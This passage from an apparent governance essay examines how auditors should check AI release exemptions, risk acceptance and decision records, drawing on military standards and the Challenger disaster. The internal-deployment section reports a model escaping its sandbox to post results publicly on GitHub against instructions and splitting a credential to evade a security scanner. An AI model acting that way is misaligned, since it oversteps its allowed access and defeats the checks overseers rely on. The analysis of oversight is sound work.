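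Version 2 is also dated 15 April, a day after the launch, so an auditor should judge the launch by the 2023 beta. In May, OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and a smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, to free users. This was a second release, to people who had not had the models in ChatGPT, and version 2 was in force by then. Version 2's clause on changed conditions covers whether the existing reports still apply. If OpenAI had exempted the first release and written no reports, there would have been nothing to compare the second release with, and the first exemption would have made it easier to exempt the second release.

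Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, a summary of TechCrunch's coverage, reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems defended the classification. He said that the model's safety considerations were substantial but different from those of frontier models. OpenAI also opened a public hub for safety results. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving a harmful answer) written by people, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test. These scores show that OpenAI did some safety testing, but they do not measure how much the model could help a weapons maker once a jailbreak had worked. Their publication in May also does not establish that the tests took place before 14 April.

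### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late documents

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in late March 2025 and called it its most capable yet. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn (2025) that the company had evaluated the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". They reported on 9 April, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that the model still had no model card, Google's name for a system card. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, about three weeks after the launch.

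Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, explains that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. Google's card promises one detailed report per model family, after general availability. The public could still use the experimental model, though, and a model may never leave that stage. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* notes, for example, that the company released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only".

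At the White House in 2023, Google promised reports for all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art. Nolan and Kahn thought Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified, and Google's advertising supports that view. Fortune reported that Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". The pledge, as Nolan and Kahn describe it, sets no deadline, so Google can argue that a late report still kept the promise. This defence is weak because people deciding whether to use the model in its first weeks had no report to read.

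The evidence that Google skipped internal review is much weaker. Google said it had tested the model before launch, and no public evidence contradicts this. An auditor could settle the matter with dated test results and, if the model had reached a critical capability level, the dated judgement on its safety case. It is less clear whether outsiders tested the model before launch. When asked in April whether British or American government testers had received it, the spokesperson did not answer. In August, after British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust, Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that its models undergo checks by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and others, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". That statement does not establish whether AISI tested the model before the public could use it.

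An auditor should also keep every version of a model card. In the April card, Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". When Google updated the card on 9 May, the promise no longer appeared in the same paragraph.

### A small test on live users

Suppose a developer sends one percent of its users' questions to a new model for a week to see whether people prefer its answers. Staff call this an experiment and plan to seek approval before the full launch. This is realistic, since Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

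The test is a release because it gives people outside the company a model they did not have. OpenAI's framework covers "any new or updated deployment" that meets its general criteria, with no minimum number of users. SB 53 is less clear because its definition of deployment excludes access that a developer gives third parties mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a developer could argue that comparing answers is evaluation. That argument is stronger for hired testers who know what they are using than for ordinary customers who do not.

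A small test reduces some risks. If the model gives bad medical advice, far fewer people receive it, and the developer can stop the test quickly. But one capable user may be enough to cause harm if the model helps with a biological weapon, and randomly sampled customers are less carefully chosen than vetted testers. A shorter review would be reasonable for a small test, but the developer should still check for the most severe dangers before it starts.

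### A model that only employees use

Giving employees a new model is also a release, though outsiders are unlikely to hear of it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* observes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. Employees can have much broader access. OpenAI staff can connect an internally deployed model to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post.

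OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited internal use, the model had instructions to post the results of a programming task only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. Outsiders had copied the method before OpenAI took the post down. In another case, the model split a login credential in two to get it past a security scanner.

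OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these incidents and added a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing the account in July 2026.

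Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework probably covered this release from the start. The model was an agent, and solving an open research problem is good evidence of a substantial advance. In its account, OpenAI mentions evaluations before deployment that failed to detect the behaviour, so it appears to have done some testing. It does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or name who approved the original access.

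An auditor should look for two approvals, one for the first deployment and one for the redeployment. The incidents had shown that the original tests were inadequate, so the first approval could not justify redeployment. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Evading a security scanner fits that description well, but OpenAI decides which cases the framework covers.

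Some staff must have access before approval, because nobody can test a model without using it. A workable rule would exempt named testers in a closed environment and require approval before other employees use the model for ordinary work. Approval at that point might still come too late for some dangers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. This supports OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation for training runs.

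### Checking an exemption

For each exempt release, an auditor should ask who classified it as exempt, under which clause, when, and on what evidence. Suppose a developer with OpenAI's rules distils a cheaper version of an existing model and launches it without review. Two days before launch, an engineer on the launch team signs the exemption form, cites the footnote on distilled models, and attaches coding scores.

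The date is fine. The signature is weak because the engineer's team wanted the launch and nobody outside it checked the form. The evidence is also thin, since coding scores provide little information about biology. But the clause is decisive, because the footnote applies only to versions of a model that had not crossed the High threshold. If the original model had crossed it in biology, the exemption fails unless the existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks of the new release. If the report does not, the release was a bypass, meaning a covered release that went ahead without a required review, even if the engineer made an honest mistake.

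Often there will be no classification form. The auditor then has to classify the release from the policy and the test results, and should report the missing classification separately. Someone's later recollection that a lawyer or executive declared the release exempt is poor evidence, and people at OpenAI have disputed such a claim about GPT-4 Turbo. The auditor also needs a list of everything the company released, because releases that nobody classified will not appear in a file of exemptions.

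Some exemptions lapse when plans change. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does not have to make a six-monthly update to a model's safety report if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. If that release slips to the following quarter, the reason for skipping the update no longer applies, and the auditor should check whether OpenAI then made the update.

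## Who may accept the risk that remains

Safeguards rarely eliminate a risk. A filter may block only 99 of every 100 requests for help with a biological weapon, and testers may have missed a way around it. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Risk acceptance is an authorized person's formal decision to proceed with a stated residual risk.

Only safeguards that work on launch day count when assessing the risk that remains. If a developer releases a model on Monday and plans to add a stronger filter on Friday, whoever accepts the risk on Monday accepts it without that filter. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, has a separate term, "target risk", for the level of risk that a programme plans to reach.

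### Acceptance, sufficiency and silence

Reviewers who find the safeguards sufficient are giving an opinion, but the person who accepts the residual risk is making a decision and may have to answer for it. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes the CEO or a delegate responsible for "accepting any residual risks", while the Safety Advisory Group only gives an opinion on the safeguards.

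Suppose the group sends the CEO a favourable report that mentions, on page 30, two jailbreaks that still work. He replies, "Great, ship it." He has approved the release and arguably accepted the risk from the jailbreaks, since he was entitled to, but nothing shows that he knew about them. Version 2 doesn't require a separate written acceptance, so an auditor should report this as a design weakness, not a breach.

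Silence is even weaker evidence that someone accepted a risk. If a risk counts as accepted when nobody objects to the launch form within 48 hours, no particular person has accepted it, and everyone who received the form can later truthfully say they never agreed.

An acceptance also cannot replace a safeguard. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. This would limit what the CEO may accept if "acceptable" had a fixed meaning, but OpenAI does not give a number for it. The Department of Defense defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". Under that definition, OpenAI's rule would not restrict the CEO, because any risk he accepted would be acceptable. The rule can restrict him only if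 somebody else sets the acceptable level beforehand.

### What an acceptance should state

Take a model that is good at finding security flaws, which a developer plans to sell to businesses. A valid acceptance would state:

- the risk, in terms more precise than "cyber misuse", for example that a customer uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers;
- how likely and how serious the developer thinks this is, and how uncertain the estimate is, including the fact that testers spent only forty hours trying to get past the monitoring;
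- the safeguards that the decision relies on, in the versions that the testers tried;
- who accepts the risk, by name and office;
- the conditions, such as selling only to customers whose identity the developer has checked;
- the date on which the acceptance expires, and any events that end it sooner.

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. The framework doesn't promise an expiry date or the name of the person who accepted the risk. An expiry date is useful because it applies even when nobody is paying attention, whereas a condition such as "until someone finds a general jailbreak" works only if the developer keeps looking for one.

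### How the US military matches risks to ranks

Risk-acceptance tiers assign each level of residual risk to a rank of decision-maker, with higher risks going to higher ranks. The US military builds its tiers from two scales in MIL-STD-882E. The severity scale runs from negligible to catastrophic, which includes any accident that could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. The probability scale runs from frequent to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million, with a further level for hazards that have been eliminated. A matrix combines severity and probability into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low.

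The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defence systems, specifies who may accept each level of risk. Suppose a cargo drone's battery can catch fire in a hangar where people work. The engineers first add a sensor that cuts the power when the battery overheats, and later switch to battery cells that are much harder to ignite.

| State of the drone | Rating of the fire risk | Who must accept it | Must the users' representative formally agree? |
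|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Catastrophic and occasional: High | The acquisition executive of the military service, or of the whole department | Yes |
| Power cut-off | Catastrophic and remote: Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer | Yes |
| Power cut-off and safer cells | Catastrophic and improbable: Medium | The program manager | No |

A fire could still kill someone, so the severity stays the same, and the decision passes to lower-ranking officials only because a fire becomes less likely. This reserves senior officials' time for the worst risks and gives the program manager a reason to make the drone safer.

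But it also gives the manager a reason to rate the risk too low. Changing "remote" to "improbable" on paper lets the manager avoid involving either the senior official or the users' representative. An auditor therefore has to check the rating before the signature. The standard helps by requiring the programme to verify that each safeguard is in place and works. It also forbids using warnings, training or protective equipment as grounds for calling a hazard eliminated.

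Acceptance must come before the programme exposes anyone to the hazard. According to slides on the policy from NDIA, an American defence-industry association, an acceptance is valid for a given configuration of the system and given operating conditions, so it doesn't cover later changes to the drone. If experience in the field shows that the risk is higher than first thought, someone of the right rank must accept the revised risk. The table above uses the 2012 matrix, but GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a September 2023 revision as the current edition.

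An AI developer could adopt the rule about configurations almost unchanged. If the CEO accepts the risk of a model that can only write text, and a product team then lets the model browse the web and run programs, the earlier acceptance doesn't cover the new product.

### Permission with an end date

American security rules for computer systems add a time limit. *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018), published by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes an authorising official responsible for deciding whether a system may run. A draft of the previous edition, available as OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Chapter 3*, describes this official's explicit acceptance of the risk as the last step before a system goes into operation.

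The authorising official can grant or refuse an authorisation to operate. According to *RMF Authorize*, a set of study notes on the process (captainhyperscaler, 2023), only this official can make the decision, and it comes with terms and conditions, a termination date or renewal schedule, and the events that trigger a review.

When a system's authorisation reaches its termination date, the system needs a new decision before it may continue operating, even if nothing about it has changed. An AI model, by contrast, normally stays on sale until someone decides to withdraw it. OpenAI's six-monthly check on its safety reports is a useful reminder, but a model's permission doesn't lapse if the company misses a check.

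Fixed dates for accepting risk suit some systems badly. A developer may adjust a model's filters every week, so an acceptance signed in January can describe safeguards that no longer exist by March. The software company Rise8 describes an alternative called ongoing authorisation, in which the official uses nearly current information about the system to determine whether the risk of keeping it running is still acceptable. This would suit an AI service fairly well, but only if the monitoring is good. If the official receives a report every morning and never responds, an auditor also cannot tell whether he or she kept accepting the risk or stopped reading. A short dated confirmation each month would show that the official still accepted it.

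### What AI developers have instead of tiers

Unlike the military's, OpenAI's "risk tiers" describe what a model can do. In the Frontier Governance Framework, a Tier 2 model can help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and a Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Moving from Tier 2 to Tier 3 does not change who accepts the risk. For details of deployment decisions, the framework refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives every acceptance to the CEO or a delegate. The CEO could in theory delegate the acceptance of even the gravest risk.

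For the worst dangers, version 2 requires more than a senior signature. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. During that halt, no one may accept the risk and continue. A complete set of tiers would need such a level at the top, because otherwise a sufficiently senior person could accept any risk. But OpenAI's rule is weaker than it looks, because the company itself specifies the standard that ends the halt.

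In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI sets no risk tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and calls its approach exploratory. It had already removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that needing help from society does not excuse OpenAI. That seems right, at least for risk acceptance. If the CEO accepts the residual risks listed under the Preparedness Framework, that acceptance does not cover manipulation, and an auditor would have to look elsewhere for someone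 who accepted that risk.

Anthropic comes closer to a tiered system by requiring the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a decision in which marginal risk plays a major role. This requirement depends on the kind of argument used, regardless of the size of the risk, so the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer can accept a very large risk by themselves if they justify it by the model's benefits alone.

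The clearest rule on who may accept the remaining risk is in METR's template, which no developer has to follow. One of its tiers begins when a model succeeds half the time at realistic machine-learning projects that take human experts at least eight hours, or when it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. Before staff may use such a model internally, a governance board and an outside organisation should both approve the safety case.

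METR drew the template mainly from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under that chapter, a company that signs the code must define risk tiers, allow a margin for error, and continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also assign responsibility internally for overseeing and owning systemic risks, for supporting and monitoring the work on them, and for providing assurance about that work. But the chapter's tiers, like OpenAI's, are based on what a model can do. The chapter doesn't prescribe which rank must accept which level of risk, so a signatory can comply by having a single person or body accept every level.

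For European releases, OpenAI makes its Irish subsidiary responsible for compliance with the code, and the subsidiary's directors oversee systemic risk. But the CEO or a delegate still accepts the risk under the Preparedness Framework. An auditor of a European release would want to know whether the Irish directors saw the acceptance and whether they could have stopped the release in Europe.

### Risks measured against a competitor's

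The military's tiers take no account of how dangerous other countries' drones are. AI developers do make this kind of comparison. In version 2, OpenAI allows itself to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and may then adjust only on three conditions:

1. It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
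2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Defenders of the clause can argue that a safeguard is worth only as much as the harm it prevents. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's refusals mostly inconvenience security researchers and students. Customers may also move to the rival, so the less careful company would take business from the more careful one. With the clause, OpenAI at least discloses the practice, whereas a company without one might do the same thing quietly.

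Tests of the two models cannot show whether the first condition is met, because that depends on how criminals would behave. Suppose 40 of every 100 serious attempts to misuse the rival's model succeed, against 2 of every 100 with OpenAI's. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until 30 succeed, it is still more protective than the rival and so satisfies the third condition. But total harm stays the same only if nearly everyone who would now succeed with OpenAI's model would otherwise have used the rival's. Some might not have heard of the rival's model, or might have found it too weak for the purpose.

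If every developer adopted the clause, their safeguards could all end up only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company. The third condition keeps OpenAI's safeguards from falling below that company's, but that company could still set the standard for everyone. The clause also has no end date, and OpenAI has not said that it would restore the old safeguards if the rival fixed or withdrew its model.

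An auditor should look for a public acknowledgement and also read the Safety Advisory Group's written reasoning, which would show how much weight the group gave a rival's model. The group already takes other companies' models into account when it judges safeguards, and this ordinary judgement needs no announcement. OpenAI could therefore conclude that weaker safeguards were enough because of a rival's model without invoking the clause.

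Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, so nobody there could accept the risk of continuing without them. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge in February 2026, which allowed someone at the company to accept that risk. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

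Anthropic defends the change with its argument about careless rivals. One might add that a promise means little if everyone expects the company to abandon it under pressure, and that accepting a risk openly, with reasons, is better than breaking a pledge. However, a pledge to pause is most valuable when a rival is close behind, because that is when the company is most tempted to continue. Approval by the board and the Trust offers some protection, but it cannot restore a limit that the company has removed.

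### Whether anyone can rate the risk

Tiers work only if people can tell which tier a risk belongs to. Engineers can estimate the risk of a battery fire by counting past fires and testing the cells, but nobody has comparable data on how often a new model will help someone start an epidemic.

The military's scales would also be a poor fit. They put any hazard that could kill someone in the top severity category, and OpenAI's framework covers only far larger disasters. Every harm that OpenAI tracks would therefore be rated catastrophic, and the risk level would depend entirely on probability, which is harder to estimate than severity. If a team rated such a disaster as improbable, the risk would be Medium, and the equivalent of a program manager could accept a small chance of killing thousands of people. The standard does allow formally approved alternatives to its matrix, and an AI developer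 would need one.

For ordinary software, the Department of Defense concedes in the standard that the probability of a function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. It therefore rates software by how bad an accident could be and how much control the software has, and prescribes analysis and testing to match. If a program leaves that work undone for the most critical software, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The program manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment asking an acquisition executive, the only official who may accept a High risk, to accept it.

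AI developers should copy this rule. OpenAI has done something similar for capabilities, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. But that practice determines which safeguards a model needs and doesn't affect who signs.

A developer could base its tiers on facts that an auditor can check, without estimating the probability of an epidemic. These facts could include whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, whether the company can withdraw it after launch, whether testers finished the required tests of the safeguards, and whether reviewers recommended release. A delegate could approve an update to a tested model with nothing outstanding, while the board would decide whether to publish the weights of a High model. Such tiers would be crude and would sometimes send a fairly safe release to the board, but they would be hard to manipulate by changing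 one word in a risk assessment.

### Whether a higher rank helps

The military's tiers are based on the assumption that a more senior person will judge a risk better. This assumption has some merit. A program manager may be judged on one drone, whereas an acquisition executive is responsible for many programs and can more easily accept a delay to one of them. Senior people can also find money for a better safeguard, while a junior manager can only request it.

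None of this makes them independent. At an AI developer with one flagship model, the CEO may have a bigger stake in the launch than anyone else in the company. Escalating the decision from a product manager to the CEO gives it to someone with more power and possibly a stronger reason to approve the release, though it also makes it harder for the CEO to claim ignorance later. A board committee is better placed to disagree, provided its members don't depend on the CEO for their seats or for everything they know about the release.

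As the risk rises, an AI developer's approval tiers should require sign-off from someone with different interests, as well as someone more senior. Approval by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is therefore worth more than another executive's signature would be.

### The people who bear the risk

Under the military's rules, the people who build a system cannot accept its Serious or High risks on behalf of its users. A representative of the users takes part throughout and must formally agree before anyone accepts such a risk. The representative must be at the same level as the person accepting the risk, so that they don't have to refuse a superior.

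Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, executives weigh risks that would fall mostly on other people, including many who have never used the product, and those people have no role in accepting the risks. This isn't unusual in business. Carmakers don't ask pedestrians to approve a new model, but governments set safety standards for cars on pedestrians' behalf. California's SB 53, by contrast, mostly holds AI developers to frameworks they have written themselves.

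It is hard to say who could represent the public. Even the military's representative speaks for the command whose people and equipment are at risk, so a family living beside the test range may have no say. A representative chosen and paid by an AI developer might be too agreeable, and one with a veto would hold enormous power without being elected. A government testing institute would have more legitimacy, but it answers to one country, and a cyberattack or an epidemic could hurt people in every country.

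A modest version still seems worthwhile. Before accepting a risk in the highest tier, the developer would show the proposed acceptance to an outside body, which would agree or object in writing. The CEO and the board could proceed over an objection, but they would have to answer it in writing. An auditor could then see what the outside body thought of the risk before the launch.

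## What a decision record has to show

A decision record is the set of documents that show what a company decided about a release, who decided it, when, on what evidence, with what conditions and despite what objections. The documents can be kept in different places, such as test results in an engineering database and the approval in the CEO's email, as long as they all concern the same release and someone can bring them together.

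| Item | What the company should keep | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in force | A copy of the framework and internal procedure as they stood on the day | Staff applied an outdated rule, or one the company had not yet adopted |
| Model version | An exact identifier for the model that testers used and for the one released | Customers got a model that nobody had tested |
| Test reports | The full reports, with dates, methods and bad results | Testing finished after the decision, or a summary left out a bad result |
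| Recommendation | The reviewers' own words, with a clear yes, no or yes on conditions | The decision-maker took a doubtful answer for a yes |
| Dissent | Each objection as the objector wrote it, and the answer to it | Managers dropped an objection on its way up |
| Decision | The approver's name, office and reasons, any risk acceptance, and the time | Someone without authority approved the release, or the approval came after launch |
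| Conditions | Each condition, with a deadline and a person responsible for it | Everyone thought somebody else was handling it |
| Proof that the conditions were met | A result for each condition, or a signed waiver | The release went ahead with conditions unmet |

The decision record has to include a saved copy of the policy in force at the time, because a link to the current version will lead an auditor to the wrong rules after the next revision.

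It is easy to forget to record whether the conditions of an approval were met or waived. Suppose a CEO approves a launch on condition that a filter first blocks 95 of 100 test jailbreaks. If the file ends with her email, an auditor can't tell whether the filter ever reached 95. The file should also include the test result, or a waiver from someone entitled to drop the condition. The CEO should hear of any waiver before launch, because she agreed to release the model with a working filter.

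### Matching the tested model to the released one

A model can change between its last safety test and its launch. Researchers may train it a little more to make it more polite, or engineers may compress it to make it cheaper to run. A version name is poor evidence that the model stayed the same, because staff can give two different files the same name.

A file hash is much better evidence. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters (64 for SHA-256, a common one). The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one of the billions of numbers in a model's weights produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with matching strings. An auditor can therefore compare the hash of the weights the testers used with the hash of the weights on the company's live servers. The second hash has to come from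 the live servers, because a copy the company hands over might be the tested file again.

If the two files have different hashes, the auditor can ask why but does not yet have a finding, because compression changes the hash even when the model behaves almost exactly as before. If the model was compressed, the company should be able to produce a log of each step between the two files and test results for the compressed version.

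Matching hashes show only that the weights are the same. The filters, the tools and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's question) are separate from the weights. If the testers tried the model with a filter that the product team later switched off to make answers faster, the weights will still match, but customers will have a product that nobody tested. The record should therefore include the settings of the whole product as well as the hash of the weights.

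### Records made at the time

Suppose an auditor reviews a March launch in October and finds no record of approval. The CEO says he approved it at a meeting and writes a memo saying so. The memo is evidence of what he remembers in October. He may be honest, but he now knows how the launch turned out and why the auditor is asking, which he would not have known if he had written an email the day before the launch.

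Memory is unreliable even when people testify within weeks of an event. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger was lost with its crew of seven after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident asked two NASA managers about a call they had both joined the afternoon before the launch, on which engineers from the rockets' manufacturer raised concerns about the cold. Judson Lovingood said he had heard a recommendation to delay, while Stanley Reinartz said he had heard questions that needed looking into. Both may have testified honestly, but one written line from the manufacturer would have settled whether it had recommended a delay.

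Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, testified that everyone had known about the problem with the seals and that the commission would find it in the readiness review papers. The commission found that the papers for Challenger's final flight did not mention it. Without those papers, the commission would have had only the testimony of Mulloy and his colleagues.

A system timestamp, which the computer adds when someone saves or approves a document, is harder to fake than a typed date, but an administrator may still be able to alter it. As an inexpensive precaution, the company can send its auditor a hash of the complete file on launch day. The auditor cannot reconstruct the secret contents from the hash, but can use it months later to confirm that nobody has changed them. Staff can still add a correction, as long as they date it and leave the original in place.

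A decision record is useful only if the company keeps it. Gomez and colleagues include a sample audit finding in which a company deleted important incident data on its ordinary schedule before anyone could investigate. They also recommend that auditors' access to the most sensitive evidence follow chain-of-custody standards, which require a log of who handled the material and what they changed.

### Evidence that an auditor could test

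In an appendix, Gomez and colleagues list the evidence an auditor would need for "reasonable assurance", which requires enough suitable evidence to guard against a wrong conclusion. Some auditing standards also allow "limited assurance" when, for example, the auditor has had restricted access. The list runs from training data to monitoring after launch, and pairs each kind of evidence with an example of a test. These entries bear most directly on a release decision:

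| Evidence | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Unredacted minutes of the board and risk committee | Did any deployment proceed despite documented unresolved safety concerns or dissenting views? |
| Statement of how much risk the company will tolerate | Did any deployment breach the stated numerical limits? |
| Saved copies of the model's weights | Does the safety-tested version match the deployed one cryptographically? |
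| Change logs for training code and settings | Did anyone make an unauthorised or undocumented change? |
| Unredacted reports from testers who attacked the model | Did the fixes address root causes, or only the particular prompts that the testers used? |
| Dangerous-capability test results | Did the testers try hard enough to draw out what the model can do? |

They also suggest looking for decisions that the safety framework stopped or changed.

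The list is illustrative, and a company may not have everything on it. Auditors will often be unable to apply the test of numerical limits, because most safety frameworks contain few such limits. The test of the minutes detects only concerns that somebody wrote down. An auditor who applied it to Challenger's readiness papers would have found no unresolved concern about the seals.

Dividing the work between auditors could create another gap. Gomez and colleagues would let generalist auditors read governance documents on ordinary company systems, while technical specialists study attack logs and capability tests in a sealed environment from which they cannot export data. This is sensible security, but it leaves the generalist knowing what the committee read and the specialist knowing what the testers found. Somebody has to compare the two, because a committee can act in good faith on a summary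 that leaves out the worst result.

### What a system card can prove

A system card can prove that the company made certain claims by a certain date. If an internal report contains different numbers, the auditor has found a false public statement. Occasionally the card alone reveals a problem, for example if it gives results for an early version of the model but none for the final one.

A card cannot show what the approver had read before the decision, and the staff who write it have little reason to mention that two reviewers objected or that someone waived a condition. Gomez and colleagues ask for unredacted minutes partly because they want to see the challenges people raised as well as the decision.

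Developers have good reasons to keep much of the record private. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details should stay confidential, and would instead give auditors secure access to governance records and staff interviews. But a developer could publish the approver's office, the date of approval, the version of the policy and the number of formal objections without helping anyone build a weapon. Outsiders could then see what the company claimed, though an auditor would still have to check it.

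### The recommendation to launch Challenger

NASA's contractors first certified in writing that their parts were ready for launch, and reviews at successively higher levels followed. On 9 January 1986 Joseph Kilminster, a vice president at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, signed his company's certificate, which did not mention the O-ring seals. The commission found nothing about the seal problem in several inches of paper from that flight's reviews, although NASA had followed the process "in a procedural sense".

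NASA had known since 1982 that a failure of these seals could destroy the shuttle. After damage on a flight in 1985, it placed a formal constraint on later launches. Mulloy then waived the constraint six times in a row, and the officials at the top of the launch process did not know about the constraint or the waivers. A record of conditions is of little use if the person who waives one does not have to tell the people relying on it.

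On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying with the seals colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12 Celsius), the lowest in their experience. NASA managers challenged this on a conference call, and Thiokol's staff left the line to confer privately. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, two of the engineers, argued against the launch until they thought nobody was listening. A senior vice president told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching. Boisjoly testified that nobody polled him or asked for his input on the final version.

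NASA asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed*, he wrote that the seals would be 20 degrees colder than on any earlier mission, that the temperature data were "not conclusive", and that if the first seal did not seat, the second one would. He included the technical concern but left out that the company's engineers had recommended against the launch and that many still opposed it.

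William Lucas, the director of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, saw the fax at about five the next morning. He already knew that some people at Thiokol had first recommended waiting. When asked later why he had not told more senior officials, he said Kilminster's signed fax indicated that the temperature would not matter significantly. He also had no formal role in the launch decision. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched had they known all the facts.

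After Kilminster read out the recommendation, Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Minutes of the call could truthfully have recorded "no objections", even though a Thiokol official told the newspaper that 15 engineers had remained opposed. Junior staff might not contradict their managers in front of a customer, so a company should ask each reviewer by name whether they disagree and keep the written answer.

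A refusal to sign can also go unrecorded. The Los Angeles Times reported that Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, usually signed such forms and had refused this time. Mulloy testified that Kilminster signed all of them. Kilminster's name on the 9 January certificate is consistent with Mulloy's account but does not prove it. The dispute would not have arisen if the form had listed everyone the company asked to sign.

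Rockwell, the main contractor for the space shuttle Challenger, was worried about ice on the launch pad, and one of its vice presidents told NASA that the company could not assure that it was safe to fly. The president of Rockwell's shuttle division later described this as a recommendation against launch, but a NASA engineering director said it had not sounded like one. The commission that investigated the accident called the advice ambiguous and concluded that the ice had not caused the accident. It also criticised NASA for appearing to require a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe. An AI developer can prevent this confusion by asking reviewers on the release form whether the evidence shows that the safeguards are sufficient, and by counting "cannot say" as a no.

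### Approvals at Meta

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots. Global News' reprint, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, reports that the rules allowed bots to engage children in romantic or sensual conversations. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

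This approval covered rules for how the bots could behave, not a launch. The evidence for it is also thin, because Reuters did not report who in each department had agreed, when they agreed, or which passages they had read.

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about the passages on children, the company removed them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and said the company should never have allowed such conversations. If he is right about the policies, the document contradicted them even though several departments had approved it. Perhaps the departments had not read the passages, or had read them and seen no problem. Someone might also have added the passages after the approval, which a hash of the approved version would reveal.

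A signature proves that an approver agreed to a document, but not that they examined it. To find out whether they did, an auditor has to look for evidence such as questions in the margin, requests for changes and earlier drafts that differ from the final one. These can be faked too, but that takes more work. A reviewer who approves 200 pages without comment may have found nothing wrong, but it is worth asking them about the contents to check that they read the document. Companies can help by having each department sign only for the sections it checked. When a lawyer, an engineer and an ethicist all sign the whole document, each can easily assume that one of the others has read the difficult part.

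### Whether records make people less candid

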